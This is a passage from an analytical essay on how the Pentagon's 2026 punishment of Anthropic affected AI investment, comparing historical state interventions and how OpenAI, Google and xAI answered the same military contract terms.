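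Such warnings are partly routine. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns xAI, warned in its filing that worse relations with government agencies could seriously harm its business, but it was describing the loss of a major customer. Anthropic, which earns almost nothing from the government, warned that the government's opinion of it could drive away commercial customers and partners, a risk that a developer can't avoid by declining military work.

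Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue, so the punishment did not silence it. Its case is weak evidence of how smaller companies would respond, because they couldn't raise $65 billion while fighting the government in two courts, as Anthropic did.

People who bought shares in November knew that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Section 4713 designation eight weeks earlier, so the $83 price already included whatever discount they wanted for political risk. The price doesn't show how large that discount was. If it was 10 percent, for example, a share would have been worth about $92 without the risk.

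Seven companies agreed to buy a further $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the offering price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia and Google were adding to stakes that Dean Ball had feared they would have to sell. The seven companies are unlikely to have agreed to this if they expected the boycott to return.

These investors also had another reason to invest, since most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments this large also weaken its position in any later dispute, because it needs customers to keep paying in order to meet them. That makes it harder for Anthropic to cut back during a boycott than it would be for a startup.

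### OpenAI over the same months

OpenAI signed the kind of contract that Anthropic refused, but Anthropic's valuation grew faster. The opposite should have happened if investors had moved their money toward compliant developers. OpenAI's record funding round in March valued it at $852 billion, more than twice Anthropic's valuation the month before. The round raised $122 billion, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation*. By early December, Anthropic had sold shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation, while OpenAI had reduced the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

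Sales explain most of the reversal. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on connecting language models to their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Business customers evidently did not follow the Pentagon's judgment of Anthropic when deciding what to buy.

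Investors may, however, value OpenAI more highly than Anthropic relative to sales. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic. This gap is consistent with a discount on Anthropic for political risk, but it is weak evidence because a target is not a completed sale, the two companies keep their accounts differently, and investors may value OpenAI's lead among consumers. Most of the gap also disappears if OpenAI's ratio is based on its annualized revenue at the end of November, about $50 billion, which lowers the ratio to 25.

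### Other causes of the same figures

Several other factors that could explain the same figures affected Anthropic's sales and valuation in 2026 much more than a Pentagon contract could.

Demand for AI grew across the industry, and Anthropic kept releasing new models, including Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of its May funding round. A company whose sales more than triple in three months because its product has become much more useful can easily absorb the loss of a few nervous customers, which is the most likely reason the punishment had no visible effect.

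The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. Within days Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, and the company told Mathews that it had set a record for new sign-ups on March 2. Because the dispute caused this goodwill, the sales figures measure the harm minus the goodwill. The goodwill was probably the smaller influence on revenue, since most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses. But it matters for what other founders can learn from the case, because a startup that sells to hospitals and has no famous app wouldn't get the same public support if it were designated.

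Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 removed most of the penalty early. When investors put money into Anthropic in May, only one designation remained in force, with some risk that the rest of the penalty would return. Anthropic completed no funding round while the full penalty applied. The funding figures therefore show that investors will back a developer that a court has largely protected, but not what they would have done if Lin had ruled for the government.

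Growth then slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The June export restrictions are a more plausible cause than the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which came on September 25, with five days of the quarter left. Business Standard reported that Anthropic complied with the restrictions by switching off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer. Some of those customers may have moved to a rival and stayed there. If so, government pressure cost Anthropic revenue, but through a different power and for different reasons.

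Ordinary commercial factors may explain the whole slowdown. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), points out that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that demand may dip in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

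Anthropic's public offering took place while AI shares were falling. Oreskovic connects the uncertainty to a change of leadership at Nvidia and growing public opposition to data centers. Anthropic's valuation was half a trillion dollars below the $2 trillion some had expected, but its quarrel with the government may not be the reason. OpenAI also had to lower its target that fall, despite its Pentagon contract, which suggests that investors had become more cautious about AI in general.

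### Records beyond the two largest developers

Anthropic and OpenAI were established companies with very large sales before the dispute, so the predictions about new founders, early investors and small contractors have to be tested with other evidence. The obvious totals are poor tests of those predictions.

A few huge deals dominate venture funding. Anthropic's rounds in February and May and OpenAI's round in March totaled $217 billion. If a hundred new AI startups had each planned to raise $10 million and all gave up, total funding would fall by $1 billion, less than half a percent of those three rounds. AI investment could therefore reach a record even if a whole generation of small companies were lost. The number of first funding rounds is more informative than the amount raised, especially if it excludes companies that were already well known.

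Counts of new companies lag because commercial databases usually add a startup when it first raises money or announces itself, which may be a year or more after its founders begin work. The most recent months therefore always look low, and an apparent drop in companies founded after February 2026 could disappear once the databases add the missing ones. The Census Bureau publishes faster data on applications for new business tax numbers, but it sorts them by broad industry and has no category for AI.

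New frontier labs are easier to identify, but they are too rare to analyze statistically. If two appeared in an average year, chance alone would produce a year with one or none about 41 percent of the time, so even a halving of the rate would take many years to detect.

Researchers can use federal contract records to count companies winning their first Pentagon award. A falling count would support the warnings that companies would turn away from military work, but the count could rise even if those warnings were right, because the Pentagon was creating openings for newcomers while frightening some of them. It had to replace Claude, and in June it promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several suppliers. The number of bidders for each contract would better indicate companies' willingness to do military work. The records also omit suppliers whose models reach the military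 through another contractor, as Claude did.

Companies' quarterly lobbying reports to Congress give their total spending, the subjects they raised and the agencies they contacted. The reports don't break down spending by subject, so the useful figure is the number of AI companies that named the Pentagon or military procurement for the first time after February 27. That count would still leave out donations to political groups, which aren't reported as lobbying. It may also leave out talks like those between Amodei and Emil Michael, because a chief executive who spends little time on lobbying doesn't have to register.

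### A chilling effect behind rising totals

Comparing exposed and unexposed companies could reveal a chilling effect even while the totals rise. The exposed group would be startups that both restrict the use of their models and sell to the government, and the unexposed group would be startups without restrictions. The comparison would count each group's funding rounds in the year before and the year after February 27. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

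| Startups | Rounds in the year before | Rounds in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With restrictions and government customers | 40 | 44 | up 10 percent |
| With government customers but no restrictions | 40 | 60 | up 50 percent |
| Both groups | 80 | 104 | up 30 percent |

In this example, funding is booming, and even the exposed startups are raising money more often than before. But they would have completed 60 rounds if they had kept pace with the other startups, and they completed 16 fewer. The general boom can't explain the shortfall, because it increased funding for both groups.

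The comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the punishment, which may be false if, say, startups with restrictions tend to work in slower markets. It can also overstate the loss, because some of the missing money may have gone to the other group. If each group would have had 52 rounds without the punishment, and investors moved 8 from exposed startups to unexposed ones, the comparison would show 16 missing rounds even though investment as a whole had not fallen. That shift would still be a chilling effect, since founders would learn to avoid restrictions.

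Researchers would also have to sort the startups by the terms they offered before February 27. Otherwise, a company that dropped its restrictions in April to raise money in May would count as an unrestricted success, even though the theory predicts that companies will do this. The share of restricted startups that still had their restrictions a year later may therefore be more informative than any investment figure. Researchers could do part of this work using published usage policies, but military contracts often contain separate, unpublished terms.

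Researchers can also use Anthropic's share price to test how much investors think the designation threatens the company. When the D.C. Circuit decides whether to rehear the case, they can compare the change in Anthropic's shares with the change in other AI companies' shares that day. Small effects won't be distinguishable from ordinary price swings, since the shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a single week around December 1, when they were joining major stock indexes. But a jump of 5 or 10 percent on news of a rehearing would imply that investors had thought the designation threatened much more than Anthropic's small sales to the government.

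## What earlier state interventions did to innovation and investment

Detecting a chilling effect among AI startups will take several years of data, but economists have already measured the effects of earlier interventions against estimates of what would have happened without them. No earlier case closely matches Anthropic's. The lessons from each depend mainly on what triggered the government's action, whether companies could avoid it by complying, and whether the government was also an important customer.

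### China's campaign against its technology companies

In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before its shares were due to start trading. It would have been the world's largest. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized China's financial regulation in a speech in late October, and many Western newspapers treated the decision as retaliation. On February 7, 2021, China issued antimonopoly guidelines for online platforms, which restricted exclusive dealing, discriminatory pricing and acquisitions. In April it fined Alibaba, a retail company Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan, or about 4 percent of its sales.

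Some smaller companies were pleased. In BloombergQuint's *China’s Startups Hope Tech Crackdown Creates New Opportunities*, Zhou Xiang, who oversaw early-stage investments at China Renaissance Group, predicted that the rules would give startups more room to grow. He had seen venture capitalists drop deals because they feared a technology giant might later enter the same market.

The opposite happened in the industries closest to those giants. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, compared 41 industries where six large platforms had a strong presence with 127 where they did not, from a year before the guidelines to a year after. The monthly number of investments in the affected industries fell 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell 17.37 percent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

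Chinese technology startups nevertheless raised a record $131 billion in 2021, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. As in the invented startup figures, funding can fall in relative terms while the total rises.

Fear of regulators is only one possible reason for the decline. The campaign also pushed the platforms out of their role as major investors in startups. By the end of 2021 Tencent had cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17 percent to 2.3 percent, and in January 2022 ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department. With fewer acquisitions by platforms, a startup's backers also had less chance of selling it at a profit. If a founder can't raise money because a big investor has left the market, that harm is not a chilling effect.

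The timing also makes the comparison less reliable. The comparison year began in February 2020, when the pandemic was driving customers to online shopping, delivery and education, so some affected industries might have slowed in 2021 anyway. In July 2021, China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and a month later it limited children's gaming time. The 41 industries include education services and game development, so the guidelines may not account for the whole difference. The comparison could also understate the damage, because regulators stopped Ant's offering three months before the guidelines took effect, and investors may already have become cautious by then.

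Money may also have moved to industries that the government preferred. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, explains that the comparison excluded industries that the state had consistently supported under its "Made in China 2025" plan, which covers robots, aerospace and new information technology. This was meant to keep out the effects of other policies. The study's main estimate therefore can't show how much of the missing investment went to those industries, and some officials might have counted such a shift as a success.

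The study supports the prediction that government pressure changes what kind of companies people start. After the guidelines, new companies in the affected industries were less likely to have business models like those of the platforms. But the worked example of a developer under threat implied little effect on the number of companies, and the 17 percent decline in China was larger than that.

The most likely explanation is that Chinese founders couldn't escape the danger by complying. A Chinese startup in 2021 had to guess which strategies regulators would tolerate once it became large, and venture investors depend on the few companies that become large. The Pentagon's demand was much clearer, because a developer could satisfy it by signing an "any lawful use" clause. The developer in the worked example also knows which restriction to drop.

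### Secrecy orders on American inventions

Within the United States, the government has also barred companies from whole lines of work. A law of July 1940 let the patent office order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. While an order lasted, the applicant could not get a patent, could not tell anyone about the invention without permission, and could not appeal. The applicant could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the Second World War, covering about one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

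*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the sudden end of the orders to study what companies did once they were free to return to the same fields. Among companies that had patented before the war and received at least one order during it, Gross tested whether those with more secret applications in a field were less likely to patent there afterwards. He also separated companies that had worked for the government's wartime research agency from those that had not.

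Companies without such a contract were more likely to leave the affected fields. When the government made an additional 10% of a company's applications in a field secret, the company's chance of patenting there in 1946–1950 fell by about 4 percentage points. The effect was nearly as large in the early 1950s and about 2.5 points in the late 1950s. Among companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, it was almost 7 points in 1946–1950. Gross found no significant effect on the research agency's contractors in any period. His estimates for them are imprecise, but during the first decade the two groups differ by more than chance would easily explain.

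A contractor could still use a secret invention in its military work, and could ask permission to share the details with military suppliers. A company with no government customer could do little with one except use it in-house. In one test of how completely the orders kept inventions off the market, Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents were. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

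The orders also slowed other inventors. Among companies without research contracts, Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year. Later patents were less likely to cite secret patents from early in the war, which had stayed hidden longer. Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years afterwards, so inventors seem to have caught up eventually. The policy also achieved its purpose, since new technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared in books before 1945.

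Patents are an incomplete measure of invention, because a company might have continued its research and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large companies should then have reacted most strongly, but small ones did. The end of the war is a more serious complication, because demand for many wartime technologies collapsed in 1945. Companies without military customers might have left those fields even without the patent office's orders. The government also did not choose its contractors at random.

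Gross also found that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Individual companies can therefore abandon a field without the field visibly declining, because others take their place.

Unlike the punishment of Anthropic, secrecy orders depended on what a company had invented, not on how it behaved. Inventors received the same order whether or not they cooperated, and could avoid another only by staying out of the field or not applying for a patent. In this respect, the orders are more like export controls on a powerful AI model than like a supply-chain risk designation.

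### When the Air Force asked companies for ideas

Government can also attract companies and investors. For decades the Air Force ran research contests for small businesses that specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open contests, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. Three officials scored each application independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked applicants won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were very similar, so the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners without the award.

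Winning an open contest raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital by about 12 percentage points, a large effect given that only 9.2 percent of all applicants received any. It also raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the program by about 11 points, compared with an average of 16.6 percent. The older contests had no detectable benefit on either measure, although their first awards were worth about $150,000 and the open ones only $50,000. Winners of the older contests were more likely to win further awards from the same program, which Howell and colleagues regard as a sign that companies were learning to rely on small government grants.

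A $50,000 award pays for very little research, so it was probably valuable mainly as evidence that the military might become a customer. The defense company Anduril won its first federal contract through an open contest in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Investors can see from its history how much a small first contract might lead to, although Anduril already had venture capital and might have succeeded without the award.

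The open contests' advantage over the older ones in helping winners raise venture capital could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percentage points. Among 507 companies that had entered the older contests before trying an open one, winning an open contest raised the chance of venture capital by only about 6 points, and after controlling for age, size and technology, Howell and colleagues could not rule out zero effect. The open contests may therefore have helped mainly the kind of startup that venture investors already liked. But in the same group, winning raised the chance of later military contracts by about 15 points, a statistically significant effect.

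Defense spending can also increase research at existing companies. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found, in data from OECD countries and French companies, that public research money led companies to spend more of their own money on research. The paper used predicted changes in defense research budgets, because officials may give money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple correlation between government and private research misleading. The finding agrees with Belenzon and Cioaca's American results for established companies.

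The open contests worked because the Air Force gave up some control and let companies decide what to build. Hegseth's January memorandum tightens control over something else, the uses that a supplier may rule out. Howell and colleagues did not study contract terms on use, so their results can't show whether an "any lawful use" clause would have kept companies out. Their results do show that military demand can attract investors to companies that also have civilian markets. Any estimate of the harm from the Pentagon's pressure has to account for companies that enter because the Pentagon is buying.

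### How the Clipper chip failed

In the 1990s the US government demanded that its technology industry give it a way to read encrypted messages, which are scrambled so that only someone with the right key can read them. It eventually failed. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for secure telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and listen to its calls.

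The chip was officially voluntary, but the government gave companies strong incentives to use it. It would buy Clipper phones for its own use and let companies export them easily. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its secure telephone, which it had originally built around a different encryption method. Few private customers wanted a phone with a key that the government could obtain. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the part that gave investigators access. The chip was effectively defunct by 1996.

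The government also had power over exports, which was harder to resist. Its rules classified strong encryption as a munition, and in the mid-1990s a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40-bit keys gave far weaker protection than the 128-bit keys available in the United States. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days.

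Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed the encryption licensing rules. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free encryption program that spread around the world after 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption code without a license, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

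Large companies lobbied against the export rules but mostly obeyed them. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a version with weak encryption abroad. In late 1996 the government offered to let companies temporarily export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build systems that would let investigators recover the keys. IBM led a group of companies that agreed to work on such systems, while others continued to demand an end to the controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

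The policy failed mainly because the government couldn't stop people from getting strong encryption. Foreign companies sold it, anyone could copy PGP, and no law prevented Americans from using it in the United States. As online shopping grew, weak encryption also endangered ordinary customers, and American companies could argue that the rules were helping foreign competitors take the market. Members of Congress from both parties took up that argument.

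No study with a comparison group supports this account, so it can't show how much business or research the controls prevented. It does show that a company could refuse to give the government access to its customers' messages and still sell strong encryption in the United States, losing only foreign sales of the products in dispute. By the definition used for frontier developers, software companies kept most of their independence throughout the dispute, which helps explain how they could continue it for nearly seven years.

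Frontier developers would find it harder to repeat this success. A volunteer could copy PGP onto a disk, but training a frontier model takes enormous sums and large numbers of chips. A designated developer's competitors also have less to gain from its victory in court than Netscape's competitors had from the end of the export controls. Those controls cost every American software company foreign sales, while a designation takes military business from one developer and leaves it for the others. Employees of rival companies and several trade groups did still support Anthropic in court.

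### How closely these cases resemble Anthropic's

All these governments acted mainly on domestic companies, as the Pentagon did, but the cases differ in other ways.

| Intervention | What triggered it | Could a company avoid it by complying? | Was the government a large customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese platform guidelines, 2021 | A platform's size and commercial conduct | Partly, but startups had to guess where the limits were | Not usually |
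| American secrecy orders, 1940–1945 | The content of an invention | No | Only for contractors |
| Air Force open contests, from 2018 | No penalty | No penalty to avoid | Potentially |
| Encryption controls, 1990s | Export of strong encryption | Yes, by weakening the product or giving the government access | Yes for secure phones, less so for ordinary software |
| Measures against Anthropic, 2026 | Refusal of a contract term, and probably public criticism | Yes, according to Hegseth's ultimatum | Yes, but it provided under 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue |

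The encryption dispute is the closest precedent for the two questions about triggers and compliance. It suggests that companies facing a clear demand will adjust their products or contracts and leave it to lobbyists, individual researchers and the courts to resist openly. This agrees with the theory, but it is only one case, and the companies also had good commercial reasons to keep selling abroad.

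The Chinese figures are probably too high for the American case. China's guidelines affected about a quarter of the industries in the study, and regulators imposed one penalty after another. The Pentagon designated one developer, a court suspended most of the punishment within a month, and other developers could avoid the same treatment by signing a clause. The most exposed American companies, those with both usage restrictions and government customers, are also a much smaller group. If they accounted for 1 percent of all funding rounds and their rounds fell by 22.66 percent, the national total would fall by about 0.23 percent.

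Government demand may matter more than either comparison suggests. Companies that depended on private customers left the fields that secrecy orders had closed to them, while military contractors mostly stayed. The Air Force later brought in new companies by giving them a realistic chance of a contract. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the Pentagon's policy will push out developers that insist on restrictions and attract others that will give them up. The defense startup Smack Technologies is an early example of a newcomer willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. More companies could then sell AI to the military, even as the military finds it harder to buy a model that comes with limits.

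This prediction depends on companies knowing what the government wants. The Pentagon's clause is clear, but the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of manipulation and the sudden export restrictions of June 2026 are much harder to plan around. If founders come to believe that a developer can accept every clause and still lose its market without warning, their position will be closer to that of Chinese startups in 2021, and the number of new companies will be more likely to fall.

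## How rival labs answered the same demand

Four frontier developers faced the "any lawful use" term in early 2026, and three of them accepted it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) had announced agreements with all four, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. It reports that all four companies had agreed to build military prototypes and exchange data with the Pentagon.

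By mid-February 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were running on the military's unclassified systems without their ordinary safeguards, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Staff used these models mostly for office work, so the new term mattered mainly on classified systems, where Claude was still the only model. One of Axios' sources admitted that the quarrel with Anthropic was helping to show the other three companies what the Pentagon expected of them. This supports Judge Lin's view that the government was making an example of Anthropic for other companies.

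### xAI

xAI agreed before the government had punished anyone. It told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and by February 23 it had signed an agreement for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The reports mention no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and xAI did not answer Axios' questions. Its owner, Elon Musk, had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety, so xAI probably gave up nothing it valued.

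Its decision is therefore poor evidence of a chilling effect, but it weakened the other developers' bargaining position. Until then, the Pentagon had no other model to use on its classified systems if Anthropic refused. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman later told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

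### What OpenAI's wording forbids

On February 23, an Axios source described OpenAI and the Pentagon as "not close" to a deal, but they reached one four days later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had sought the first two. The contract extracts that OpenAI also published are considerably narrower than the red lines.

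OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" but bars using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. No law bans them either, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Anthropic wanted to exclude these weapons even where they were lawful, so OpenAI's contract did not give equivalent protection. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*.

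The original wording on surveillance had a similar gap. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. But the government can lawfully buy location and browsing records in bulk, so the Pentagon could probably have used OpenAI's models to search them as long as some internal rule applied. Anthropic's talks had reportedly broken down over this point. Techdirt, citing The New York Times, wrote that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified intercepts but wanted a legally binding promise about commercial data.

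OpenAI then obtained something close to that promise. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 percent after the announcement. The open letter from OpenAI and Google employees added to the pressure. On March 2, OpenAI published additional terms under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

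Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, doubts that the addition does much. She reads its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", as letting the Pentagon decide what the law allows. But buying commercial data is already lawful, so the phrase about it would have no effect if the new terms banned only what the law bans. Courts usually avoid reading a contract that way. The word "intentionally" is a bigger weakness, because the Pentagon could say that it found information about Americans by accident during another task. EFF, a digital rights group, called such qualifiers "weasel words".

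| Use of the model | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's contract, February 27 | OpenAI's contract after March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon that current policy permits | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mass tracking of Americans with purchased data | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden if deliberate |
| Deliberate tracking of one American | Not clearly covered | Allowed within existing law | Forbidden on the plainest reading |
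| Information on Americans found by chance in foreign intelligence work | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The March terms also kept the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from using OpenAI's models. OpenAI wrote that serving them would take "a new agreement". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman called it "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange.

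OpenAI says its contract will keep applying today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. The published extracts don't clearly support this, because they give a date only for Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers to law and policy in general. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* also argued that contract law doesn't usually work that way. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, OpenAI might not be able to hold it to the old version.

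### Whether OpenAI can enforce its limits

OpenAI has given up more legal control than Anthropic was willing to, but has more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The military can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. The company runs and updates the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. Cloud-only access makes such weapons harder to build but doesn't rule them out, since a drone with a radio link could take instructions from a model in a data center.

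Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens. But nobody outside the deal knows which side prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use. In a January memorandum, Hegseth asked for models without such constraints. Since September, the Pentagon has also been able to cite the D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate", which seems to cover any supplier whose product declines a task. Altman told his staff he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If it does annoy them, the safeguard will last only while the Pentagon wants the model enough to tolerate it.

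The legal remedies look weak. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. Tillipman says many of these deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules and have only the dispute procedures the parties negotiate. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was one, and OpenAI's probably is too, since its updated contract expanded a prototype deal from the same month.

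*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of that updated contract also asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when the company objected. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement hours later. If OpenAI is right, it privately got the Pentagon to drop a term without being punished, but if the lawyer's original statement was correct, the company gave up more than it has admitted.

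In July OpenAI restated its limits in more flexible language. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) called the three red lines "contractual restrictions" and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses. But the accompanying principles oppose the use of force only "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". They don't require a human decision on every action, and they allow some work on targeting after closer review. This is nearer to the Pentagon's directive than to the flat ban announced in February. The July post still repeated the February wording on autonomous weapons, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described as a ban.

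### Google's two answers

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after several thousand employees protested. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. The government did not designate Google or tell contractors to avoid it, and in 2025 it offered the company one of the four prototype agreements. Google's refusal did not stop Maven. Palantir built its own tools for the program, and Claude reached the military's classified networks as part of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

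In April 2026 Google amended its existing contract so that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The terms are classified, and the public knows them only through an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays the source's account that the two sides agreed the military shouldn't use Gemini for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google has no veto. That wording could be read as permitting even mass surveillance if people supervise it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On the available evidence, Google's limits are the weakest of any company that announced any.

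*Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations* reports that more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked the company not to sign. The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, and it failed. At least three people have since left over the company's military work. A director left in June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). The engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned, as *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October, and so did the researcher Alex Turner.

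A developer that resisted a term before February 27 and accepted it afterwards would suggest a chilling effect, and Google comes closest to fitting that description. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recalls senior managers insisting that Google wouldn't cave. However, the Times had described Google as "close" to a classified deal before the government punished Anthropic, and Google signed a month after Judge Lin had suspended most of the punishment. Google may simply have wanted the business. If fear had been its main reason, it would more likely have signed in early March, when the threat was greatest.

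Google did turn down one project, withdrawing in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. As in 2018, no punishment followed. The Pentagon could give the work to someone else when Google declined a project, whereas Anthropic was publicly refusing to change the terms of a product that the military already depended on.

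### Eight suppliers by May

On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it now owned xAI. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details. Emil Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

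Having several suppliers is a sensible precaution against hold-up, but it also makes each one easier to replace. Warren cited a Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that had not yet publicly released a model. Its inclusion fits the pattern of earlier interventions, in which government demand brought in newcomers willing to work on the government's terms.

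### Who could afford to refuse

If circumstances explain the four answers, Anthropic should differ from the others in some way that made refusal cheaper.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the term | Refused | Accepted, with some limits | Accepted, with weaker limits | Accepted |
| Importance of government sales | Under 1 percent of revenue | Small | Very small | Major customer of its owner |
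| Other models available for classified use when it answered | Grok, just signed | Claude and Grok | Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models | Claude |
| Suppliers that also serve the military | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Nvidia | Nvidia, but mostly its own cloud and chips | Nvidia, but largely its own data centers |
| Ownership | Independent | Independent, under a nonprofit foundation | Part of Alphabet | Part of SpaceX |
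| Employee pressure | Many joined for its safety aims | Against the deal | Against the deal | No large public protest |
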